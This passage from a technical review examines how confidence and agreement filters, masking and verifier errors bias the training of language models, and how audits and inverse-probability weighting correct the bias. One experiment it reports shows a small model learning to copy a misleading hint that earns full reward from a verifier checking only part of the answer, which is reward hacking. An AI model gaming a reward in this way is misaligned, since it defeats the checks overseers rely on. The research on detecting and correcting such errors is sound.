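The filter helps the smallest of these models mostly because it leaves easier puzzles, but that explains none of its benefit to the two largest. The last two rows compare filtered puzzles with random ones, both with correct labels. Filtered puzzles were better for two models and about one percentage point worse for the other two. Leaving out the puzzles that the weak model found difficult therefore did little or no harm on average, though the average could hide a loss on the hardest puzzles.

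Automatic verifiers give a similar result. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) divided mathematics problems by how easily a rule-based verifier can check the answer. On problems whose answers can take many forms, one version of the verifier rejected 32% of the correct answers and another rejected 61%. The researchers trained two models with reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems and tested them on hard-to-verify problems, using a language model to compare each response with a reference answer.

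| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 47.1% | 27.0% |
| Easy to verify | 57.1% | 30.3% |
| Hard to verify | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Half of each | 58.9% | 28.2% |

Both models did better on hard-to-verify problems after training only on easy-to-verify ones than after training on hard-to-verify ones. When the supervisor is unreliable on some type of case, a model can improve more on that type by not training on it. For Qwen3-4B, however, training on half of each type worked even better.

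### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on checkable problems also improves open-ended conversation, which, unlike a hard-to-verify mathematics problem, has no single right answer. They trained a base model, which had no previous training as an assistant, with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 4.3% to 29.9% when the prompts were mathematics problems scored by a verifier, and to 61.2% when they were chat prompts scored by a reward model.

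Training on checkable problems produced a large gain, though some of it may come from learning to give complete answers. Using more checkable problems did not close the gap. An existing model trained on 46 times as many, from many fields, reached only 30.3%. Training on mathematics prompts reached only 34.3%, even when the reward model scored the answers. Closing the gap seemed to require both practice on open-ended prompts and a supervisor that could judge the answers.

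People may largely agree about what makes a good packing list, even though no verifier can check one, so an open-ended prompt is not necessarily contested. Yin and colleagues' results show that the benefits of checkable tasks fade as prompts become less similar to those tasks, but they don't show how the model handles questions that divide people.

### Disputed tweets

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, come closer to that question. They had five people judge whether each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter was offensive. After removing careless annotators, they found that most disputes came from real differences in interpretation, for example over rhetorical questions or anger with no clear target. They then trained classifiers on tweets with different levels of annotator agreement. The results below are F1 scores, which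 combine precision and recall. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Training tweets | Number | Score on unanimous tweets | Score on 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.860 | 0.574 |
| Unanimous only | 900 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 only | 900 | 0.662 | 0.567 |

Training on clear and mildly disputed tweets gave the best result on the disputed ones. This supports dropping the most contested cases, but that training set was also twice as large. When both training sets had 900 tweets, training on 3–2 tweets scored slightly better on other 3–2 tweets than training on unanimous ones did, but far worse on clear cases.

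The labels on the disputed tweets still carried information. Adding these tweets to the 1,800 others lowered the average score over all test tweets from 0.755 to 0.745, but adding them with random labels lowered it to 0.719. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that neither removing such tweets nor labeling them by coin toss is the right strategy.

The highest achievable score on this test is also low. Suppose a share $p$ of the population would call a tweet offensive. The chance that five people split three to two for "offensive" is $10p^3(1-p)^2$, and the chance that they split three to two against is $10p^2(1-p)^3$. The ratio of the two is $p$ to $1-p$. If $p$ is 60%, a classifier that always predicted the population's majority opinion would match the five people's majority label on only 60% of the tweets that split three to two. Scores of 0.55 to 0.57 may therefore be close to the best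 possible, and the small differences between them are weak evidence of which model best captures the disagreement.

Scoring against the majority label also penalises a classifier that often agrees with the two dissenters, even if their reading is reasonable. The test cannot detect overconfidence, because a classifier that gives "offensive" a 99% probability scores the same as one that gives it 60%.

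### Half-hidden pedestrians

Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, studied ambiguity in street photographs, where someone may be too blurred or hidden to recognise as a person. They measure it from annotators' answers to "Is this a human being?":

$$\alpha = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n_?}{n}\right) \cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n - n_?} - \frac{1}{2}\right|,$$

where $n_?$ of the $n$ annotators could not tell. If six of ten say yes, two say no and two can't tell, the ambiguity is 0.6. The dataset had only one label per figure, so the researchers used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered.

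One pedestrian detector was trained on all the figures, and another only on those with an ambiguity score below 0.65. The second detector had fewer false alarms and a better overall balance between false alarms and missed pedestrians, even when the test included ambiguous figures. But it missed slightly more real pedestrians, and it did worse overall on tests that included heavily hidden people. Ambiguous figures were often the hidden ones, so the filter had removed many of the examples that could teach a detector to recognise hidden people.

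Most of these cases are hard rather than contested, because the figure behind a parked van either is a person or isn't. Dropping them improved the average but worsened results on one type of case, and missing a half-hidden pedestrian may be the most serious mistake a car can make. Schwirten and colleagues recommend inspecting the ambiguous cases before removing any, and collecting or generating more examples of whatever type the filter depletes.

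### How masked responses can drift

In reinforcement learning, the probability of a masked response can still change, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. For illustration, suppose a model gives good responses 10% of the time, bad ones 60%, and ones that nobody can judge 30%. Good responses get a reward of 1 and bad ones 0. The developer masks the unjudgeable responses and uses the mean reward of the judged ones as the baseline.

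That mean is $0.1/0.7 = 0.143$, so the advantages are +0.857 for good responses and −0.143 for bad ones. In a softmax policy, each kind of response has a raw score, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Multiplying each advantage by its probability gives the average push on the raw scores: +0.086 for good responses, −0.086 for bad ones and 0 for unjudgeable ones. The bad responses have more probability to lose, so the sum of the exponentials shrinks, and every response whose score stayed the same becomes more likely. With $g$ and $b$ for the probabilities of good and bad responses, the log-probability of an unjudgeable response changes by

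$$\frac{g\,b\,(b - g)}{g + b} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.043$$

per unit of step size. At first, half of the probability that leaves the bad responses goes to the unjudgeable ones. The direction reverses once good responses outnumber bad ones. If training continues in small steps, the probabilities pass through these stages:

| Stage | Good | Bad | Unjudgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
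| Start | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Good and bad equally likely | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Unjudgeable back to its starting share | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Bad responses nearly gone | 88% | 1% | 11% |

The drift is therefore temporary if training continues long enough, but a developer who stops early would end up with a model that gives more unjudgeable responses than before. In a real network, responses also share parameters, so an unjudgeable response would become even more likely if it resembles the good ones and might become less likely if it resembles the bad ones.

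Scoring unjudgeable responses can cause a much stronger drift than masking them. Suppose good responses score 1, bad ones −1 and unjudgeable ones 0, and the mean score is −0.5. An unjudgeable response then has an advantage of +0.5, and its log-probability rises by 0.27 per unit step. With the same rewards, masking would raise it by 0.086, about a third as much.

Masking unjudgeable responses and scoring them 0 differ most on hard problems, where the model may never give a good response. If it doesn't, masking leaves only responses that score −1, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. Scoring unjudgeable responses 0 makes them the best available, so training pushes the model toward writing them.

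### Confidence on contested questions

There are good reasons to think that skipping contested cases in training could make a model overconfident about them. Filtering by agreement can make a reward model's margins several times too large, and the cases that remain mostly have clear winners. The closest direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose models had strong preferences on tied pairs after training without any ties, although those ties did not involve people who disagreed.

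Anand and colleagues' classifiers gave lower probability to the majority label on posts that divided annotators, but the classifiers had trained on those posts. Anand and colleagues also trained a model on each annotator's votes and examined the posts where the majority-label classifier had given the majority's answer less than 50% probability. On those posts, the new model gave higher probability to the dissenters' votes than to the majority's. This is partly a selection effect, because the original classifier already leaned away from the majority on these posts. The result suggests that a model can learn something from dissenting votes, but it doesn't show how a model behaves when it never sees the disputed posts.

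A direct test would train the same model several times, keeping, softening or skipping the contested cases while holding the amount of data equal. It would then compare the model's probabilities on new contested questions with the votes of many people. Leonardelli and colleagues varied the training data but reported only agreement with the majority, while Anand and colleagues measured confidence but did not vary which posts they included. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave to future work whether their filter suppresses particular ideological viewpoints.

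Theory cannot replace such a test. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends learning theory to requirements that a model never encounters in training, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how those requirements relate to the ones it does encounter. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure how well training on easy-to-supervise tasks carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. Generalization to contested questions is easier to measure. Nobody can say which answer on rent control is correct, but a developer can use a survey to check whether the model's confidence matches how people divide.

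## Detecting the bias and correcting it

A survey can show whether a finished model's confidence matches how people divide, but by then the developer has already paid for the training. Earlier checks cost less and help to locate the cause. A developer can make four checks in this order:

1. Log every case that training skips.
2. Report coverage for each topic and each group of annotators.
3. Audit a random sample of the skipped cases and another of the kept ones.
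4. Test the trained model separately on contested cases and on hard ones.

### Counting what training skipped

The log should hold the prompt, the responses, every vote or score, the rule that rejected the case, and the probability that the case would have been accepted. In reinforcement learning, it should also list the groups that GRPO skips because all their rewards are equal, and any reduced weights, since a response with a weight of 0.1 contributes almost nothing. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) cites a warning that datasets often outlive the algorithms that selected them. Without the log, someone who reuses the data can't tell what is missing.

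The log makes it easy to calculate coverage separately by type of prompt or by annotator. In the earlier example, where a filter kept 760 of 800 clear prompts and 40 of 200 contested ones, this would show that coverage was 80% overall but only 20% for contested prompts. Coverage by annotator would show whose votes the filter rarely keeps. Coverage figures for small groups need a margin of error. If a filter keeps 4 of 20 prompts in some dialect, its long-run coverage there could be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

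A breakdown covers only the categories that somebody thought to mark. Random audits can turn up the others.

### Auditing skipped and kept cases

In an audit, the developer sends randomly chosen cases to a trusted judge, or collects new votes on them if they may have no right answer. Suppose the developer audits 100 of the 800 kept prompts and 100 of the 200 skipped ones. On average, the first sample will contain 5 contested prompts and the second will contain 80. Those 85 prompts make up 42.5% of the audited prompts, although only 20% of the original prompts were contested. The audited figure is too high because a skipped prompt was four times as likely to be audited as a kept one.

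Inverse-probability weighting, described earlier for selective labels, corrects this. Each audited prompt that was kept had a one in eight chance of being audited, so it counts as eight prompts. Each audited prompt that was skipped had a one in two chance, so it counts as two. The estimate becomes 5 × 8 + 80 × 2 = 200 contested prompts, which is correct. For any kind of case, the weighted estimate is correct on average, provided that the developer knows each case's chance of selection.

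Kept cases need votes from new annotators because five people can agree by chance. If 72% of people prefer answer A, five new annotators would all agree only about a fifth of the time, and twenty almost never would. An audit can also miss rare errors. If it finds no mistakes in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be 3%.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a rule for dividing audits between uncertain and confident decisions. Auditors check every decision with a confidence below some threshold, and a small random share $\gamma$ of the rest. Whenever they find an error, the threshold changes by

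$$\eta\,\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that this decision had of an audit, $\alpha$ is the share of errors that the developer accepts missing, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. An error below the threshold, where $\pi = 1$, lowers the threshold by $0.1\eta$. An error in a spot check raises it by $17\eta$, because it stands for about 20 confident mistakes, most of which nobody saw.

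Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape an audit stays close to $\alpha$, however poor the confidence scores are. The gap is at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$, where $n$ is the expected number of errors. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point would take an expected 12,000 errors. In their tests on news articles, statements about climate change and photographs, the share of errors that escaped was generally close to $\alpha$.

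The rule governs an AI system's decisions, but a developer could also apply it to training labels. The rule assumes that auditors are always right. In the news test, any difference from the reference label for an article's political leaning counted as an error, but some of those differences may have been legitimate disagreements.

Error rates also change as a model learns, so audits, like Hu and colleagues' certificate, need to be renewed regularly. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a method for systems that change over time. The method checks random cases from a recent window and calculates an upper limit on selective risk for that window.

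### Testing the trained model

The developer should set the test cases aside before the filter runs, since a test set drawn from the filtered data would have the same gaps as the training data. For hard cases, the developer should get trusted answers and measure accuracy separately at each level of difficulty. For contested cases, the developer should collect votes from many people and compare the model's probabilities with the whole distribution of those votes.

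KL divergence can reveal overconfidence, unlike accuracy against the majority, which missed it on the disputed tweets. Suppose 72% of people prefer answer A. A reward model that gives A a 72% chance of being preferred has a divergence of zero from the human split, while one trained only on unanimous votes gives A 99.1% and has a divergence of 0.74.

The measured divergence also depends on the number of votes per question. With five votes, even a perfect model would have an average divergence of about 0.12, because five votes rarely match the true split. With 100 votes, the measured share is accurate to within about nine percentage points, and a perfect model's average divergence is close to zero.

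For a model that writes answers, the developer must first decide what to compare with the votes. The developer could ask the model how people divide on rent control, or sample many answers and count how many take each side. The two tests may give different results, because a model could estimate the split well and still argue for the same side every time.

### Why the training record is not enough

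*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer cannot tell from training records alone which of the responses a verifier accepted are wrong. This holds even when the records include every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. A developer therefore cannot avoid the cost of audits by searching these records for the verifier's mistakes.

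The proof compares two possible worlds in which a verifier accepts the same two programs. Only the first program is correct in one world, and only the second is correct in the other. The verifier gives both programs a reward of 1 in both worlds, so training makes the same updates and produces the same record. Any method that uses only the record must reach the same conclusion in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them.

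Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this argument:

- **Detection.** An alarm for accepted errors goes off just as often when there are none.
- **Identification.** For any accepted response, there is a possible world in which the method's verdict on it is wrong at least half the time.
- **Control.** No adjustment based on the record can guarantee to make accepted errors less likely without also making correct responses less likely.

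The proof assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that the verifier accepts every correct response. Dropping the second assumption only adds possible worlds, so the limits remain. The most important assumption is that nothing outside the record links a response's content to its correctness. A programmer who notices that a program fails on an empty list uses outside knowledge. Moya and colleagues therefore rule out a general guarantee, but a monitor may still work well on a particular task.

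The result applies to many confidence filters. If a developer calculates confidence from the probabilities of the model being trained, that score is part of the record, and no threshold on it can guarantee that the kept updates are free of accepted errors. A separately trained reward model brings in outside information, although it may share the verifier's mistakes.

Developers also can't count on more training to reduce accepted errors. Moya and colleagues give an example with one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, each with its own raw score. If the accepted error starts out more common than the correct response, training increases the error's share of the accepted responses.

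### Correcting updates with audits

Moya and colleagues then use audits to supply the missing information. Auditors check each accepted response with a known probability $\rho$. From the errors they find, the method estimates the direction in which accepted errors become more likely:

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{errors found}} \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $n$ counts all the responses, including those that nobody audited. If auditors check a quarter of the accepted responses, each error they find counts four times, to account for errors in the responses they didn't check. Masking the audited errors would only stop training from rewarding those responses, whereas this correction also discourages unaudited errors.

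Moving directly against $\hat h$ could also make correct responses less likely, because all responses share the model's parameters. The researchers therefore remove the part of $\hat h$ that lies along the reward gradient $\hat g$:

$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g^\top \hat h}{\lVert \hat g\rVert^2}\,\hat g.$$

Subtracting $v$ from the update leaves the overall acceptance rate unchanged to a first approximation, so any probability the correction removes from accepted errors goes to accepted correct responses. Moya and colleagues prove that errors become less common and correct responses more common if the audits cover all the accepted errors and the correction is stronger than the verifier's push toward errors. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

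They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last pair, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about that pair and wrong about the rest. Copying the hint therefore earned a full reward. The results table shows performance on test prompts after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs.

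| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with direct correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with direct correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

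With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to copy the hint, and the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses. Auditing every accepted response amounts to having a perfect verifier, so the last two rows are more interesting. The projected correction needed only about 72 audits per run to reach 95.2%.

The projection did not improve the final result, but it sped up learning. With full auditing, the projected correction reached 85.0% correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the direct one. The experiment did not test the simpler option of giving audited errors a reward of zero, which might have worked as well. The auditors' labels were also always right, which they would not be on a real task.

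Random selection seems to matter. In simpler simulations with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed set of responses instead. When that set included only a small share of the errors, errors remained common at the end of training.

### Weighting the kept cases

A developer can also use inverse-probability weighting to restore the original mix of cases in the training data. In the example, 760 of the 800 clear prompts remain, so each gets a weight of 800/760, or about 1.05. Only 40 of the 200 contested prompts remain, so each gets a weight of 200/40, or 5. The weights add up to 1,000, and contested prompts again make up a fifth of the total weight.

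The price is more noise, because a few cases now carry much of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average:

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{760 \times 1.05^2 + 40 \times 5^2} \approx 543.$$

The filter left 800 prompts, and weighting makes them worth about 543.

As with selective labels, weights cannot correct for a type of case that the filter never keeps. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimated average loss is then too low by exactly the missing cases' contribution.

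Weights also don't restore dissenting labels. The weight of 5 treats the 40 surviving contested prompts as typical of all 200, but about 99% of their labels are A, although only 72% of people prefer A. Weighting corrects the proportions of the topics, but it leaves that figure at 99% and gives those labels five times the influence, so the model learns the false consensus faster.

### Keeping some uncertain cases at random

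Giving every case some chance of staying in the data fixes both problems. Instead of dropping all 200 rejected prompts, the developer could keep a random quarter of them, which would average 10 clear prompts and 40 contested ones. These 50 get a weight of 4, and the 800 that passed the filter keep a weight of 1. After weighting, contested prompts again account for 200 of the 1,000, and the effective sample size is 625, higher than before.

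If the developer also keeps every vote, the data again includes the dissent that the filter removed. The prompts that failed the filter are the ones annotators split on, so they hold nearly all the votes for B. With the weights, B's share of the votes on contested prompts averages the correct 28%. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which prompts are contested.

Keeping a smaller share reduces precision further. If only a random tenth is kept, each retained prompt has a weight of 10, and the effective sample size falls to 357.

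These cases also have the least reliable labels, and a weight of 4 multiplies the effect of any mistake by four, so it makes sense to spend part of the appeal budget on them before training. If a wrong label could do serious harm and nobody can check it, the developer can use the retained cases only for audits and tests.

Random checks also keep a filter from getting stuck at an overly strict threshold. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, study a system that releases a language model's answer only if its confidence passes a threshold. The system loosens the threshold once it has enough evidence that a looser one would be safe, and that evidence has to come from answers the current threshold rejects. If the verifier checks only the released answers, the error rate stays under control, but the threshold can never loosen.

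Their main method therefore runs the verifier on every answer, including the ones the system withholds. When this is impractical, the system can check a random fraction $\pi$ of all the answers and weight each check by $1/\pi$. Khosravi and Huo prove that the safety guarantee still holds, but the upper bound on the expected time to approve a looser threshold grows by up to a factor of $1/\pi$, which is ten if the system checks a tenth of the answers.

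A training filter that learns only from the cases it kept has the same problem. If it starts out too strict about some topic, it will never collect the evidence that the supervisor's labels there are good.

### When removing the bias makes a network worse

Active querying distorts the data in the opposite direction from a confidence filter. It picks out uncertain and unusual cases, so the labelled set contains too many of them. Farquhar and colleagues worked out weights that correct this. If a developer labels $M$ of $N$ cases one at a time, the case chosen at step $m$ gets the weight

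$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the method chose it. Under purely random selection, every weight is 1. Suppose the developer labels 100 of 1,000 cases. If the first case had ten times the average chance of selection, its weight is 0.19, and if it had half the average chance, its weight is 1.90. Because no unlabelled case may have a zero chance of selection, a method that would always take the most uncertain case has to choose at random sometimes.

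The weights removed the bias from estimates of the average loss, as intended. They also improved linear regression, where a single line has to fit every case and too many unusual points pull it away from the rest. But they did not help neural networks. When Farquhar and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the weighted versions did about as well as the unweighted ones or slightly worse.

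Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new cases. Active querying selects difficult cases, which biases the training loss upward. Removing the second bias leaves the first with nothing to offset it.

This explanation does not apply to confidence filters, which keep the easy cases. Their bias makes the training loss look too low, as overfitting does, so the two effects add up instead of cancelling. By Farquhar and colleagues' reasoning, correcting a confidence filter is therefore more likely to help than correcting active querying. But the corrective weights may have little effect on flexible networks, because these can fit common and rare cases at the same time. Farquhar and colleagues cite Byrd and Lipton, who had earlier questioned the value of such weights in deep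 learning for any purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights more confidently for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting to the training data is no longer an issue. Two 2026 papers, one by Gibbs and colleagues and one by Khosravi and Huo, extend this use to monitoring with inverse-probability weights, and prove guarantees that hold while the system is changing. Moya and colleagues add evidence that the weights can work in training a language model, but their weights scale up corrections to wrong verdicts and do not restore a mix of topics. A developer who wants to rebalance filtered preference data should therefore train one model with the weights and one without, then compare them on the contested and hard test cases.
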